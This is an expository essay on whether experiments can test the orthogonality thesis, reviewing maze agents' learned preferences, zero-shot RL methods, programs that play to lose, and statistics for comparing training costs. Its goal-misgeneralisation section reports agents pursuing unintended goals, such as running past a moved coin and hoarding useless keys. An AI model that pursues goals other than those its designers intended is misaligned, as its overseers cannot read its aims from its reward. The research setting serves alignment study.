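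The agents saw images of small mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, each containing an object to reach. The object was a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended if it had not reached the object after 200 steps. The agents trained for 3 million steps with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

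Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black goals, which gave them 96 more agents. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that sometimes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. That made 298 agents in total.

Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one each agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had not rewarded one choice over the other in most of these mazes, so the agents might well have behaved erratically.

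The agents' choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. An object with 400 more points than another should win about 91% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, which could not have happened if the agents' preferences were circular.

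The agents did not always prefer what Brown and Young had rewarded. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about this kind of network. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents trained on equally specific rewards could generalise differently. One trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

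Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross continued to favour blue objects and diamonds, even though it received no reward for them in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a much weaker preference for the new one. Two agents trained on the same final reward could therefore have different preferences.

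Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version based only on the last stage of training fitted the agents' choices much worse than the full model. A version that included both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model. An agent's earlier goals therefore mattered a good deal, but the order in which it learned them mattered less.

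The full model also assigns each feature a strength, such as 8.9 for crosses and 1.6 for black. Brown and Young fitted these strengths to the agents' final choices, so the strengths measure how much each feature influenced what an agent went on to pursue. Brown and Young call them feature-specific learning rates, but the values don't show that agents learned to reach crosses more than five times as fast as black objects. The agents may have needed similar amounts of training to reach every goal.

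The learning curves would be better evidence about this, but Brown and Young publish them only for selected agents and do not compare how quickly agents learned the 12 goals. With only one run per agent, a gap between two curves could also be due to chance. The goals required the same route-finding in the same kind of maze, so any consistent difference in training time would have come mostly from how easily the network could learn to recognise each object. Black objects, for example, might have been hard to pick out against black walls.

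The curves show that how easily an agent learned a goal depended on what it had learned before. Agents often earned less reward when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. Some saw no drop because they were already pursuing a feature that the new object shared with the old one.

### Training once for every reward

All the agents described so far trained on particular rewards. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, as in reward-free exploration, the agent receives its reward function only after it has learned about its environment, but it must then act well immediately, without planning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, remark that this is easy if one ignores practicality, because one could list every possible reward function to some level of precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. A practical method has to exploit what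 different tasks have in common.

Their preferred method uses forward-backward representations. It works because an agent can calculate an action's value for any reward function if it knows how often it will visit each state afterwards. Suppose an agent in a doorway expects 3 visits to the kitchen and 1 to the hall if it goes left, and 0.5 and 3.5 if it goes right, with later visits counting for less. If only kitchen visits earn points, at 1 each, going left is worth 3 points and going right is worth 0.5. If each kitchen visit instead loses 1 point and each hall visit earns 2, going left is worth −1 and going right is worth 6.5. The agent can use the same visit counts for both reward functions, so it needs to learn them only once.

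In practice there are too many states to count visits to each one. The visits also depend on what the agent does after its first move, which depends on the reward. The method therefore summarises every reward function as a list of d numbers, called z, and works as follows:

1. During training, a network B assigns a list of d numbers, B(s), to each state s. A network F assigns another list, F(s, a, z), to each combination of state, action and summary. Training adjusts the two networks until multiplying F(s, a, z) and B(s′) entry by entry and adding up the results predicts how often the agent will visit s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The prediction is relative to how common s′ is in the training data.
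2. When somebody supplies a reward function r, the agent calculates z by averaging r(s)B(s) over a sample of states.
3. In each state, the agent takes the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest.

If the predictions in step 1 were exact, this would give the best policy for every reward function. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a value of z and improves the policy for that value, so the agent does practise on something. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the training "pseudo reward-free".

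### What a short summary can hold

Touati and colleagues used a list of 50 numbers for most of their experiments. A short list can sometimes be enough for many goals. If an agent can step either way around a ring of n squares, the sine and cosine of its angle around the ring are enough for it to reach any square. This works because cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest when the agent's position s equals its destination g, is a weighted sum of those two features. On a ten-by-ten grid, four features are enough for all 100 destinations.

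Other rewards do not fit into the summary. Suppose there are four equally common rooms, and B assigns each a single number: 1, 1, −1 and −1. If only the first room has a reward, of 1 point, then z is 0.25. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward function the agent is in effect using, which here is 0.25 in the first two rooms and −0.25 in the others. The agent will treat the second room as just as good as the first. If the first room is worth 1 point and the second is worth −1, then z is 0, and the agent has no basis for preferring any room.

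Longer lists have the same problem. If there are 10,000 equally common states and each has an independent random reward, a list of 50 numbers can capture only about 0.5% of the variation on average. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, although the agent may still do reasonably well on others.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact summary needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A robot whose joints can be at any angle would need infinitely many. They also show that if the summary has too few numbers, the error in the predicted value of the best policy is arbitrarily large for some reward functions. An agent can misjudge how many points each action is worth and still rank the actions correctly,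 so these errors don't by themselves mean that it will behave terribly. The paper concludes only that the policy may not be the best one.

They also found that the original method is hard to train even when its list is long enough. F determines the agent's policy, and the policy determines the visits that F has to predict, so each keeps changing as the other does. In an environment with only three states and three actions, the predictions still contained errors after 100,000 updates. Zheng and colleagues designed a simpler version, called one-step FB, that predicts visits under the fixed policy that produced the training data. Its errors in the three-state environment almost vanished. But the agent improves on the original policy only once, so it may miss behaviour that takes several rounds of improvement to find.

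### How much the scores vary between tasks

Touati and colleagues tested the forward-backward method and ten alternatives on 13 tasks. The tasks included reaching 20 places in a maze, making a two-legged body stand, walk, run or flip, and making a four-legged one jump. The agents first learned from existing records of movement, without any rewards. For most tasks, they then received 10,000 states with their rewards and used these to calculate z.

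For comparison, the researchers trained agents on each task separately with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same records with the rewards added. The forward-backward agents scored 81% as much as the TD3 agents on average across all tasks and sets of records, and 85% with the best set of records. The next best method averaged 74%.

These figures are impressive for agents that had never trained on the tasks, but the 81% is relative to TD3's performance, which was sometimes poor. One set of records was so poor that even TD3 did badly on every task with the four-legged body, so an agent could match it there and still do badly. Touati and colleagues also point out that their experiments were small, their environments had no randomness, and no method of this kind can handle tasks too different from what the records contain.

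Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on a wider range of tasks. They reimplemented all seven because earlier studies had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The table gives some of the average scores for four methods. ICVF and HILP learn a measure of how far the agent is from a goal.

| Tasks | Original forward-backward | One-step FB | ICVF | HILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 | 393 |
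| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 | 116 |
| Four-legged body | 246 | 645 | 546 | 352 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 23 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 13 | 30 |

The benchmarks score different tasks in different ways, so it makes more sense to compare the numbers within a row than within a column. ICVF does much better than one-step FB on the walker but only half as well on the cheetah. HILP is the worst of the four methods on the cheetah but does ten times as well as one-step FB at moving the cube. Which tasks go well therefore depends heavily on the method, as it did with the ten-step lock.

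Zheng and colleagues suspect that one-step FB does badly on tasks like moving the cube because the agent receives a reward only in the goal state, so its summary of the task comes from the list of numbers for a single state. The walker's rewards, by contrast, are spread over many states.

The data an agent learns from may matter as much as the method. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent learning from a fixed dataset can make serious errors about actions that seldom appear in it. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) tries to avoid this by having the agent collect its own data. The agent trains several copies of F and explores where their predictions disagree, since disagreement suggests that it hasn't yet learned what happens there. According to the paper, this approach needs less data than other ways of exploring.

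The stated aim of this research is an agent that can optimise any reward function. But Touati and Zheng and their colleagues tested their agents on benchmark tasks that people had chosen, such as walking and moving cubes, not on rewards drawn at random. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the agents would optimise patternless rewards, which are the hardest to represent in a short summary.

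None of the studies compared how much training different goals take to reach the same competence:

| Study | Rewards | What the researchers measured | What they did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Random weighted sums of the numbers describing a body, 64 at once or one alone | Distance travelled and turns made | How well the agents scored on the random rewards |
| Sowerby and colleagues | About 5,000 random rewards with the same best policy | How often a table-based learner preferred the right action | Learning speed for other policies, or with neural networks |
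| Brown and Young | Reaching one of 12 objects in a maze, sometimes followed by another | Which of two objects agents reached first in new mazes | A comparison of training speed for the 12 goals |
| Touati and colleagues | 13 benchmark tasks, revealed after training | Score as a percentage of an ordinary algorithm's score on the same data | Performance on random rewards |
| Zheng and colleagues | Benchmark tasks in ten groups, revealed after training | Average score of seven methods, and prediction errors in a three-state environment | Performance on random rewards, or scores relative to the best possible |

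## Can such experiments confirm or refute the possibility reading?

A training experiment can confirm the possibility reading for the pairing of goal and competence that it produces, because a single example proves that something can exist. A failed experiment can't refute the reading. Similarly, someone who has tried a million wrong codes on a safe with a ten-digit code hasn't proved that no code works, because 9,999 million are left.

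A successful run also shows more than the simple planner does, because a trained agent runs on a real computer and is therefore physically possible.

Failed runs are even less conclusive than wrong codes because nobody can list all the ways to train an agent. A sceptic has to rule out every one of them, as Armstrong noted, and a failed run tests only one algorithm with one network and one budget. A different algorithm might succeed quickly, as happened with the lock.

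### From one pairing to nearly every pairing

The possibility reading is about nearly every pairing of a goal with a level of competence, and each successful experiment supports only a small part of that claim. If an agent pursues a goal in a maze with a competence of 0.83, then agents with that goal and any lower competence are possible too. The result doesn't show that a competence of 0.95 is possible, or that an agent could pursue another goal equally well.

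There are infinitely many goals, so no list of successes will cover nearly all of them, but random sampling would help estimate what share is out of reach. Suppose experimenters draw 12 goals at random from some stated distribution and all 12 runs reach the required competence. If 22% or more of the goals in that distribution were out of reach, the chance of 12 successes would be about 5% at most. With 300 successes out of 300, the same reasoning puts the unreachable share below about 1%.

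The estimate applies only to the distribution of goals that the experimenters sampled. Brown and Young's 12 goals were all coloured shapes in small mazes, so even a perfect record on them would be little evidence about goals that concern paperclips or the digits of pi. Failed runs don't show that a goal is impossible. If 30 of the 300 runs failed, the experimenters could still be fairly confident that most goals in the distribution are possible, but they would have learned nothing definite from the 30 failures.

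### What would refute it

A proof could refute the possibility reading, which failed training runs can't do. One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is enormous. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. A reader of his page replied that one might as well argue that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. A proof covering all whole numbers shows that none does. The reader thought there were probably theorems of this sort about intelligence and goals.

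Yudkowsky answered that he uses the argument from size mainly to weaken the intuition that AIs will all want some particular thing, and that his later arguments are stronger. The reader's comparison still describes well what a refutation would involve. A refuting theorem couldn't cover every conceivable agent, because the simple planner can be given any computable goal. It would have to be about agents with limited computing power, or agents that can rewrite themselves. It would also have to rule out a large class of goals, since defenders already accept isolated exceptions such as the goal of being stupid.

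Another way to refute the reading would be to find a mechanism by which greater intelligence changes an agent's goals, whatever its design, as reliably as evidence corrects beliefs. An agent that starts out convinced the sky is green will, if it reasons well, check a sensor and change its mind. Yudkowsky argues that a preference for paperclips is different, because an agent with this preference wouldn't expect to get more paperclips by making the preference depend on a sensor reading.

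Researchers could train agents on many different goals, make them steadily more capable, and see whether their goals converge. If this happened in ten very different designs, it would be a good reason to look for a general explanation. But without that explanation, researchers couldn't rule out that an eleventh design would keep its goal.

### How much a success should change someone's mind

Even where experiments prove nothing, they can make the possibility reading more or less probable. How much they do so depends on the alternative. Consider two rival views:

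- Goals and competence pair freely up to roughly the human level, but all agents far above it come to share certain goals.
- Goals and competence don't pair freely at any level, so even a simple agent can't become good at something pointless.

Suppose a maze agent learns to pursue an arbitrary goal competently. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column is for someone who started out thinking the possibility reading and the rival equally likely.

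| Rival view | Probability of success if the possibility reading is true | Probability of success if the rival is true | Ratio | New probability of the possibility reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals converge only above the human level | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| No free pairing at any level | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 95.1% |

The success of maze agents is strong evidence against one rival to the possibility reading, but almost no evidence against the other, the view that goals converge only above the human level. Both that view and the possibility reading predict that maze agents will succeed.

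More successes of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they aren't independent evidence. Someone who expects convergence only above the human level, and who has watched ten maze agents succeed, will be almost certain that the eleventh will too. Even if 100 successes were independent, the ratio of 1.01 would grow only to about 2.8, and the probability would rise from 50% to 74%.

With these numbers, a failure would change the probability of the possibility reading more than a success would. A failure has probability 0.02 under the possibility reading and 0.03 under the view that goals converge later, so it would lower the probability of the possibility reading from 50% to 40%. That drop would be reasonable only if nobody could investigate the failure. If a longer run or a bug fix then produced a competent agent, the reason for the drop would disappear.

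Opponents of the thesis mostly make claims about highly intelligent agents. Strong moral internalists, for instance, make no prediction about a maze agent, because it can't understand moral truths. Experiments with simple agents therefore count most heavily against a view few people hold, that intelligence restricts the goals of even simple agents.

### Narrow skill and general intelligence

Armstrong defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that can achieve goals "in varied and general situations". A maze agent and the chess engines mentioned in *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* can't do this, so they show only that a goal can be combined with skill at one task, which is less than the thesis claims.

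The best reply is that people are already generally intelligent agents with very different goals. Armstrong notes that great scientists have included humanitarians such as Darwin, vindictive men such as Newton, and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. He also lists religious saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who used to enjoy public executions. If even one person has ever had a particular motivation, human-level intelligence is compatible with it. People are therefore better evidence on the question of generality than any number of maze agents.

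The evidence from human beings is also limited. They have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so their goals probably cover only a small part of what is possible. Vindictiveness may also be a trait or a passing motive rather than a final goal. And since all these people had human-level intelligence, they are no evidence against the view that goals converge above that level.

Defenders could also reply that the goal enters a general system at a single point, as it does in the simple planner. If so, an experiment in which one learning algorithm works for many narrow goals would be a small model of what happens in a general system. But the narrow experiment doesn't show whether general systems work this way.

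### Low and high competence

Experiments on weak agents have a similar problem, because they mostly support the part of the thesis that least needs support. If a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, then a mediocre one is too, since one can make the brilliant one worse, but the reverse doesn't follow.

One can reply that a limit on the goals highly intelligent agents can have would probably show up gradually. Researchers could train small, medium and large networks on the same 100 goals. If the networks became competent at 80, 90 and 97 goals respectively, there would be no sign that greater ability narrows the range. If the numbers were 90, 70 and 40, the larger networks would be learning fewer of the goals, although a different training method might fix this.

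This is a sensible way to look for a limit, but a steady trend is reassuring only if the limit would appear gradually. Water cooling from 20°C to 1°C shows no sign that it is about to freeze. Someone who thinks that goals converge once an agent can reflect on them would expect these same results from agents that can't reflect.

### Which goal does a trained agent have?

Researchers can also be wrong about which goal an agent has. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the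 end.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation. In training, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the score couldn't show which an agent had learned.

A fairly high score in new levels may not show that an agent wanted the coin either. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may simply come from the ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

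Researchers can do better by separating the possible goals. The agents might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall next to the coin at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so different parts of the system had apparently learned to track different things.

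Several kinds of evidence would support the claim that an agent has a particular final goal:

- It brings about the same result from very different starting points. Armstrong says that if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. This test is easy to pass, since even a thermostat brings a room to the same temperature on warm and cold days.
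- It pursues the thing even when researchers separate it from whatever accompanied it in training, as they did when they moved the coin.
- It changes its behaviour when its usual approach would miss the target. *CoinRun* describes an agent, trained with a method called ACE, that turned back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck.
- It pursues the thing even when this no longer helps it to get anything else.

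The last kind matters because it separates a final goal from an instrumental one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests afterwards. The agents then went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. They had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but they kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped.

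An agent might also have habits but no goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent that reliably went to the wrong square was goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had memorised a route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The test considered only the squares of the grid as possible goals, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

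Goal misgeneralisation does little to refute the possibility reading. An agent that skilfully runs right still pairs a goal with competence, even though nobody asked for that goal. A coin-seeking agent seems possible too. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Much the same skill at the game can therefore serve either goal. Misgeneralisation does show that an agent's goal can't be read directly from its reward function.

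### Programs that play to lose

Board games are among the clearest examples because their rules define exactly what counts as winning. A program that searches several moves ahead also has an explicit score for comparing positions, so a programmer can reverse the score without changing the rest of the program.

In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins. nyanyan.dev's *Egaroucen* (2021) presents a program that tries to finish with as few as possible. Its developer made it from Egaroucid 5 Light, which won a contest for strong Othello programs, and believes it is the weakest in the world. Edogawa's *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it* reports that another program, "The weakest AI Othello", had about 4,000 wins and 1.29 million losses against people, a win rate of 0.3% excluding draws.

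These figures don't by themselves show skill at losing, because a program that placed its discs at random would also lose to most people who were trying to win. Losing is difficult only when the opponent is trying to lose too. The records therefore can't settle Garfinkel's guess that Deep Blue with a minus sign in its code would be worse at losing than the original was at winning.

Antichess solves this problem because both players are trying to lose. A player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move. In *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024) built an antichess program modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search explores what they lead to, and the network learns from games the program plays against itself. The program could play intermediate opponents but not stronger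 ones. Algeskog and colleagues think that its slowness held it back and that more training would have made the network more accurate, so its modest strength isn't evidence that the goal limits how well a program can play.

MultiAra, a project with more training behind it, supports every chess variant on the website Lichess, including antichess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A sister program, ClassicAra, plays ordinary chess. *Release of MultiAra and Working With CrazyAra Engines* calls MultiAra very strong at variants and says it became the best program at the variant Horde by 350 rating points, enough to score about 88% against the previous best. The announcement gives no rating for antichess and mentions weaknesses in other variants, such as poor endgames in Atomic chess.

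Antichess changes more than the goal of chess. It also forces players to capture whenever they can and lets them lose their king. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) includes a smaller but cleaner change of goal. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on several altered versions of chess, with the same settings each time. In one version, the pieces move as usual but stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win. The researchers report that the trained models played at a high level.

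These programs are good evidence against the view that competence at every level requires a sensible goal. Much the same machinery that plays ordinary chess can play to give away its queen, a goal that looks absurd by the standards of ordinary chess. The best chess programs are also far stronger than any human player, although they process only the board and have no way to evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. Someone who expects goals to converge above the human level must therefore mean the human level of general intelligence.

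## Can such experiments confirm or refute the accessibility reading?

The accessibility reading is easier to test than the possibility reading because it is a claim about how much training a goal takes, which researchers can measure. If a procedure reliably needs 2 million steps to reach one goal and 3 million to reach another, it doesn't reach them equally easily. Researchers can show this without ruling out untried designs, because the claim is about that procedure.

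Any reliable difference in the amount of training two goals require, however small, refutes exact equality. Even a 1% difference would do so, though it wouldn't matter to anyone who builds AI or worries about it. Researchers can detect almost any difference with enough runs. If the true difference were 1%, and repeated runs on the same goal typically varied by 20%, about 6,300 runs per goal would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

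A more sensible test is whether the amounts of training required are equal within a factor k, either outright or after allowing for task difficulty. If researchers state k in advance, a trivial gap can't refute these claims, and defenders can't rescue them by choosing a larger k after seeing the results.

### What else could cause a gap?

One goal may take more training than another because its task is harder, as opening a ten-step lock is harder than opening a one-step lock. The difference may then have little to do with the learner's ability to take on one goal rather than the other. Researchers can divide the amount of training by a measure of task difficulty, but the result may depend on the measure. Comparing goals that are certain to be equally difficult is better.

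The reward for one goal may also be sparser, which can slow learning even when the best policy stays the same, as Sowerby and colleagues found. Researchers should give the same rewards at the same points for both goals, then repeat the comparison with a different pattern of rewards to see whether the gap remains.

Another possible cause is that a programmer spent weeks adjusting the settings for one reward and then tried the other reward only once. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and to details of the code. Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning the settings on a goal outside the comparison and then keeping them fixed. If they tune separately for each goal, they are comparing two procedures, and they should at least put the same effort into both.

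Researchers may also choose goals they expect to be easy, or odd goals they expect to fail. To prevent this, they can draw goals at random from a list or distribution published in advance, and report every run. They still won't find the largest gap between any two goals, but they can test a claim about nearly every goal in that distribution.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

A low limit on training steps can make a hard goal look easy. Suppose researchers train ten agents on each of two goals and stop every run after 3 million steps. All ten agents reach the required competence on goal A, with a mean and median of 1.9 million steps. On goal B, four agents reach it, after 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2 million steps, and the other six don't reach it before the limit. The mean for the successful four is 1.5 million. If the researchers left out the other six, they would conclude that goal B takes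 about a fifth fewer steps than goal A, even though most of the runs on it failed.

Statisticians call the six unfinished runs censored observations. We know that each would have taken more than 3 million steps, but not how many more. *Run2Survive* (2020), a paper on choosing between algorithms by their running times, argues that dropping such runs wastes information and that replacing them with made-up values distorts the data. If we counted each of them as exactly 3 million steps, the mean for goal B would be 2.4 million, which is still too low. The median is more useful. Since more than half of the runs on goal B took over 3 million steps, the median is above 3 million and at least 1.58 times the median for goal A.

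When runs stop at different times, perhaps because some computers crashed, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It estimates the share of runs that have not yet reached the threshold. Each time d of the n runs still going reach the threshold, the estimator multiplies this share by 1 − d/n. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logical formulas, some of which the researchers stopped before they finished.

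Suppose two out of ten runs reach the threshold at 1 million steps, leaving 80% that have not. A crash then ends three runs at 1.5 million steps. If one of the remaining five reaches the threshold at 2 million, we estimate that 0.8 × 4/5, or 64%, of runs need more than 2 million steps. Dropping the three interrupted runs would have given 57%, and assuming that none of them would have reached the threshold by 2 million steps would have given 70%. The method works only if the interruptions are unrelated to how well a run is going, so stopping runs because they look hopeless would bias the estimate.

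Allowing more training per run reduces the problem. If ten runs on goal B all failed with ten times the median amount of training needed for goal A, the median for goal B would almost certainly be more than ten times as high.

### Goals that are exact relabellings

The best way to control for task difficulty is to compare goals that are relabellings of each other. For example, an experiment could use mazes that each contain a cross and a ring in random places. Some agents earn a point for reaching the cross and others for reaching the ring, and touching the wrong object ends the episode with no reward. Each maze has an equally likely counterpart with the cross and the ring swapped. A policy that finds crosses would find rings equally well if the two objects were swapped in its input images. Both goals therefore have the same best possible score, the same score from acting at random and the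 same difficulty of finding a route. If rings still take more training, the reason must lie in the learner, perhaps in how its network processes shapes.

This design also separates the two readings of the orthogonality thesis. Suppose agents learn to find crosses, but every run on rings fails. A programmer could take a successful agent, add code that swaps crosses and rings in its input, and get an agent that finds rings just as competently. The failed runs would be evidence against the accessibility reading, but the possibility reading would still be true for both goals.

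A relabelling has to be exact in the images the network receives, which may differ from what a person sees. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, apparently because they had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about 50% of the time, but gems only about 20%. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the backgrounds were uneven across the images' red, green and blue channels. If someone had compared how much training agents needed to reach lines and gems in these mazes, any difference might have been due to how often each object vanished.

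Some relabellings make no difference to the learner either. In their second stage of training, Brown and Young left out blue goals because they expected the same results as for red ones. Red and blue each occupy one colour channel, and nothing in a new network favours either. Researchers could therefore predict that new agents would need as much training to reach red crosses as blue ones, so finding this would be no evidence for the accessibility reading. But the comparison would be a useful control, because a clear difference would probably be due to a mistake in the mazes or the code.

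Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, describe a symmetry of this kind in networks that learn from labelled examples. In a fully connected network, every input feeds into every unit of the first layer. If the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, standard training methods will do equally well on ordinary images and on images with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) makes the same claim for gradient descent. The shuffled images may be much harder for a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small patches of an image. No fixed shuffling of pixels turns crosses into rings wherever they appear, so this symmetry doesn't guarantee that crosses and rings will be equally hard to learn.

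### The experiment, step by step

A good experiment on the accessibility reading could go as follows:

1. The researchers build small mazes, each with a cross and a ring, and check that both are always visible in the images the network receives. Like Ramanauskas and Şimşek, they leave out dead ends, so that an agent can always reach one object without touching the other.
2. They set up two tasks that differ only in which object earns the point.
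3. They choose a threshold. A random agent reaches the right object first in about half of the mazes and a perfect agent does so in all of them, so a competence of 0.9 means reaching the right object first in 95% of new mazes.
4. They choose several algorithms and several kinds of network, and tune the settings of each on a third object, such as a triangle.
5. They do a few pilot runs to see how much the training cost varies, and use the results to choose the budget and the number of runs.
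6. Before the main experiment, they publish these choices, the factor k and the method of analysis.
7. They train each combination of algorithm and network on both goals with many random seeds, which are numbers that determine the starting weights and the mazes. They record how many steps each run takes to reach the threshold and keep the runs that never reach it.
8. They do the same with red and blue crosses as a control.
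9. They calculate the ratio of the two costs separately for each procedure, then repeat the experiment with other pairs of shapes from a list they drew up in advance.

The researchers need many seeds because luck can make a large difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, and found just one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. That result concerns what agents pursue after training, but a few unusual runs could also distort an average of how much training agents need.

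### When are two costs close enough?

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they perform equally well, especially after only two or three runs per method, though researchers often say it does. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers try to reject the assumption that the methods differ by at least some margin, fixed before the experiment. The researchers calculate a 90% interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, which keeps the chance of a false claim to about 5%.

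When comparing amounts of training, the margin can be a ratio. If k is 1.25, the whole interval for the ratio has to lie between 0.80 (1/1.25) and 1.25 for the amounts to count as equivalent. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, also counts two methods as different if the interval lies completely outside the margin, and treats the test as inconclusive if the interval lies only partly inside it.

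Suppose researchers train 20 agents on each goal and find that rings take 1.08 times as much training as crosses, with a 90% interval of 0.92 to 1.27. The interval extends beyond 1.25, so they haven't shown that the amounts are within a factor of 1.25 of each other. It also includes 1, so they haven't shown that the amounts differ. They should report the experiment as inconclusive.

With 40 agents per goal and the same ratio, the interval would have been about 0.97 to 1.21, which would establish equality within a factor of 1.25. With 160 agents per goal, it would have been about 1.02 to 1.14. That interval excludes 1 but stays within the factor of 1.25, so the same data would refute exact equality and support the looser claim. Researchers have to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval gives the result they want makes a false conclusion more likely.

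Knopov and Shvai show how easily an experiment can be too small to establish that two training methods perform equally well. In their example, researchers trained an image model twice with each method and compared how well the results could tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The average scores differed by about 0.006, and the margin for counting the methods as equal was 0.01. Even if the methods performed identically, two runs of each would establish equality only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference was as large as the observed one.

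They also give a formula for the number of runs. For an 80% chance of establishing equality when there is no true difference, each method needs about

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin. To use this for a ratio of costs, we can take logarithms, so that δ is ln 1.25, or about 0.223. If σ is 0.3, a run typically costs up to about a third more or a quarter less than usual, and the formula gives 31 runs per goal. If rings really cost 1.08 times as much as crosses, a similar calculation gives about 53.

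Small mazes make repeated training runs practical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used simpler mazes, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. At that speed, 31 runs on each of two goals would take about 41 hours instead of 2,480.

A pilot can give a misleading value for σ. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds. When they estimated σ from five pilot runs in each of two groups, they planned too few runs about two thirds of the time. In about 60% of cases, ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5% of seeds. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance to plan raised the share of experiments that correctly established equality from 66% to 80% at one of the margins they tried.

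### How far would a result carry?

A result applies directly only to the procedure that produced it. Li and colleagues describe a task in which a network must decide which of two colour channels in an image is stronger overall. With standard training methods, the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. A convolutional network can learn the task from a fixed number of examples, however large the image is. A large enough fully connected network could compute anything that the convolutional network can, but it needs far more examples to learn this task.

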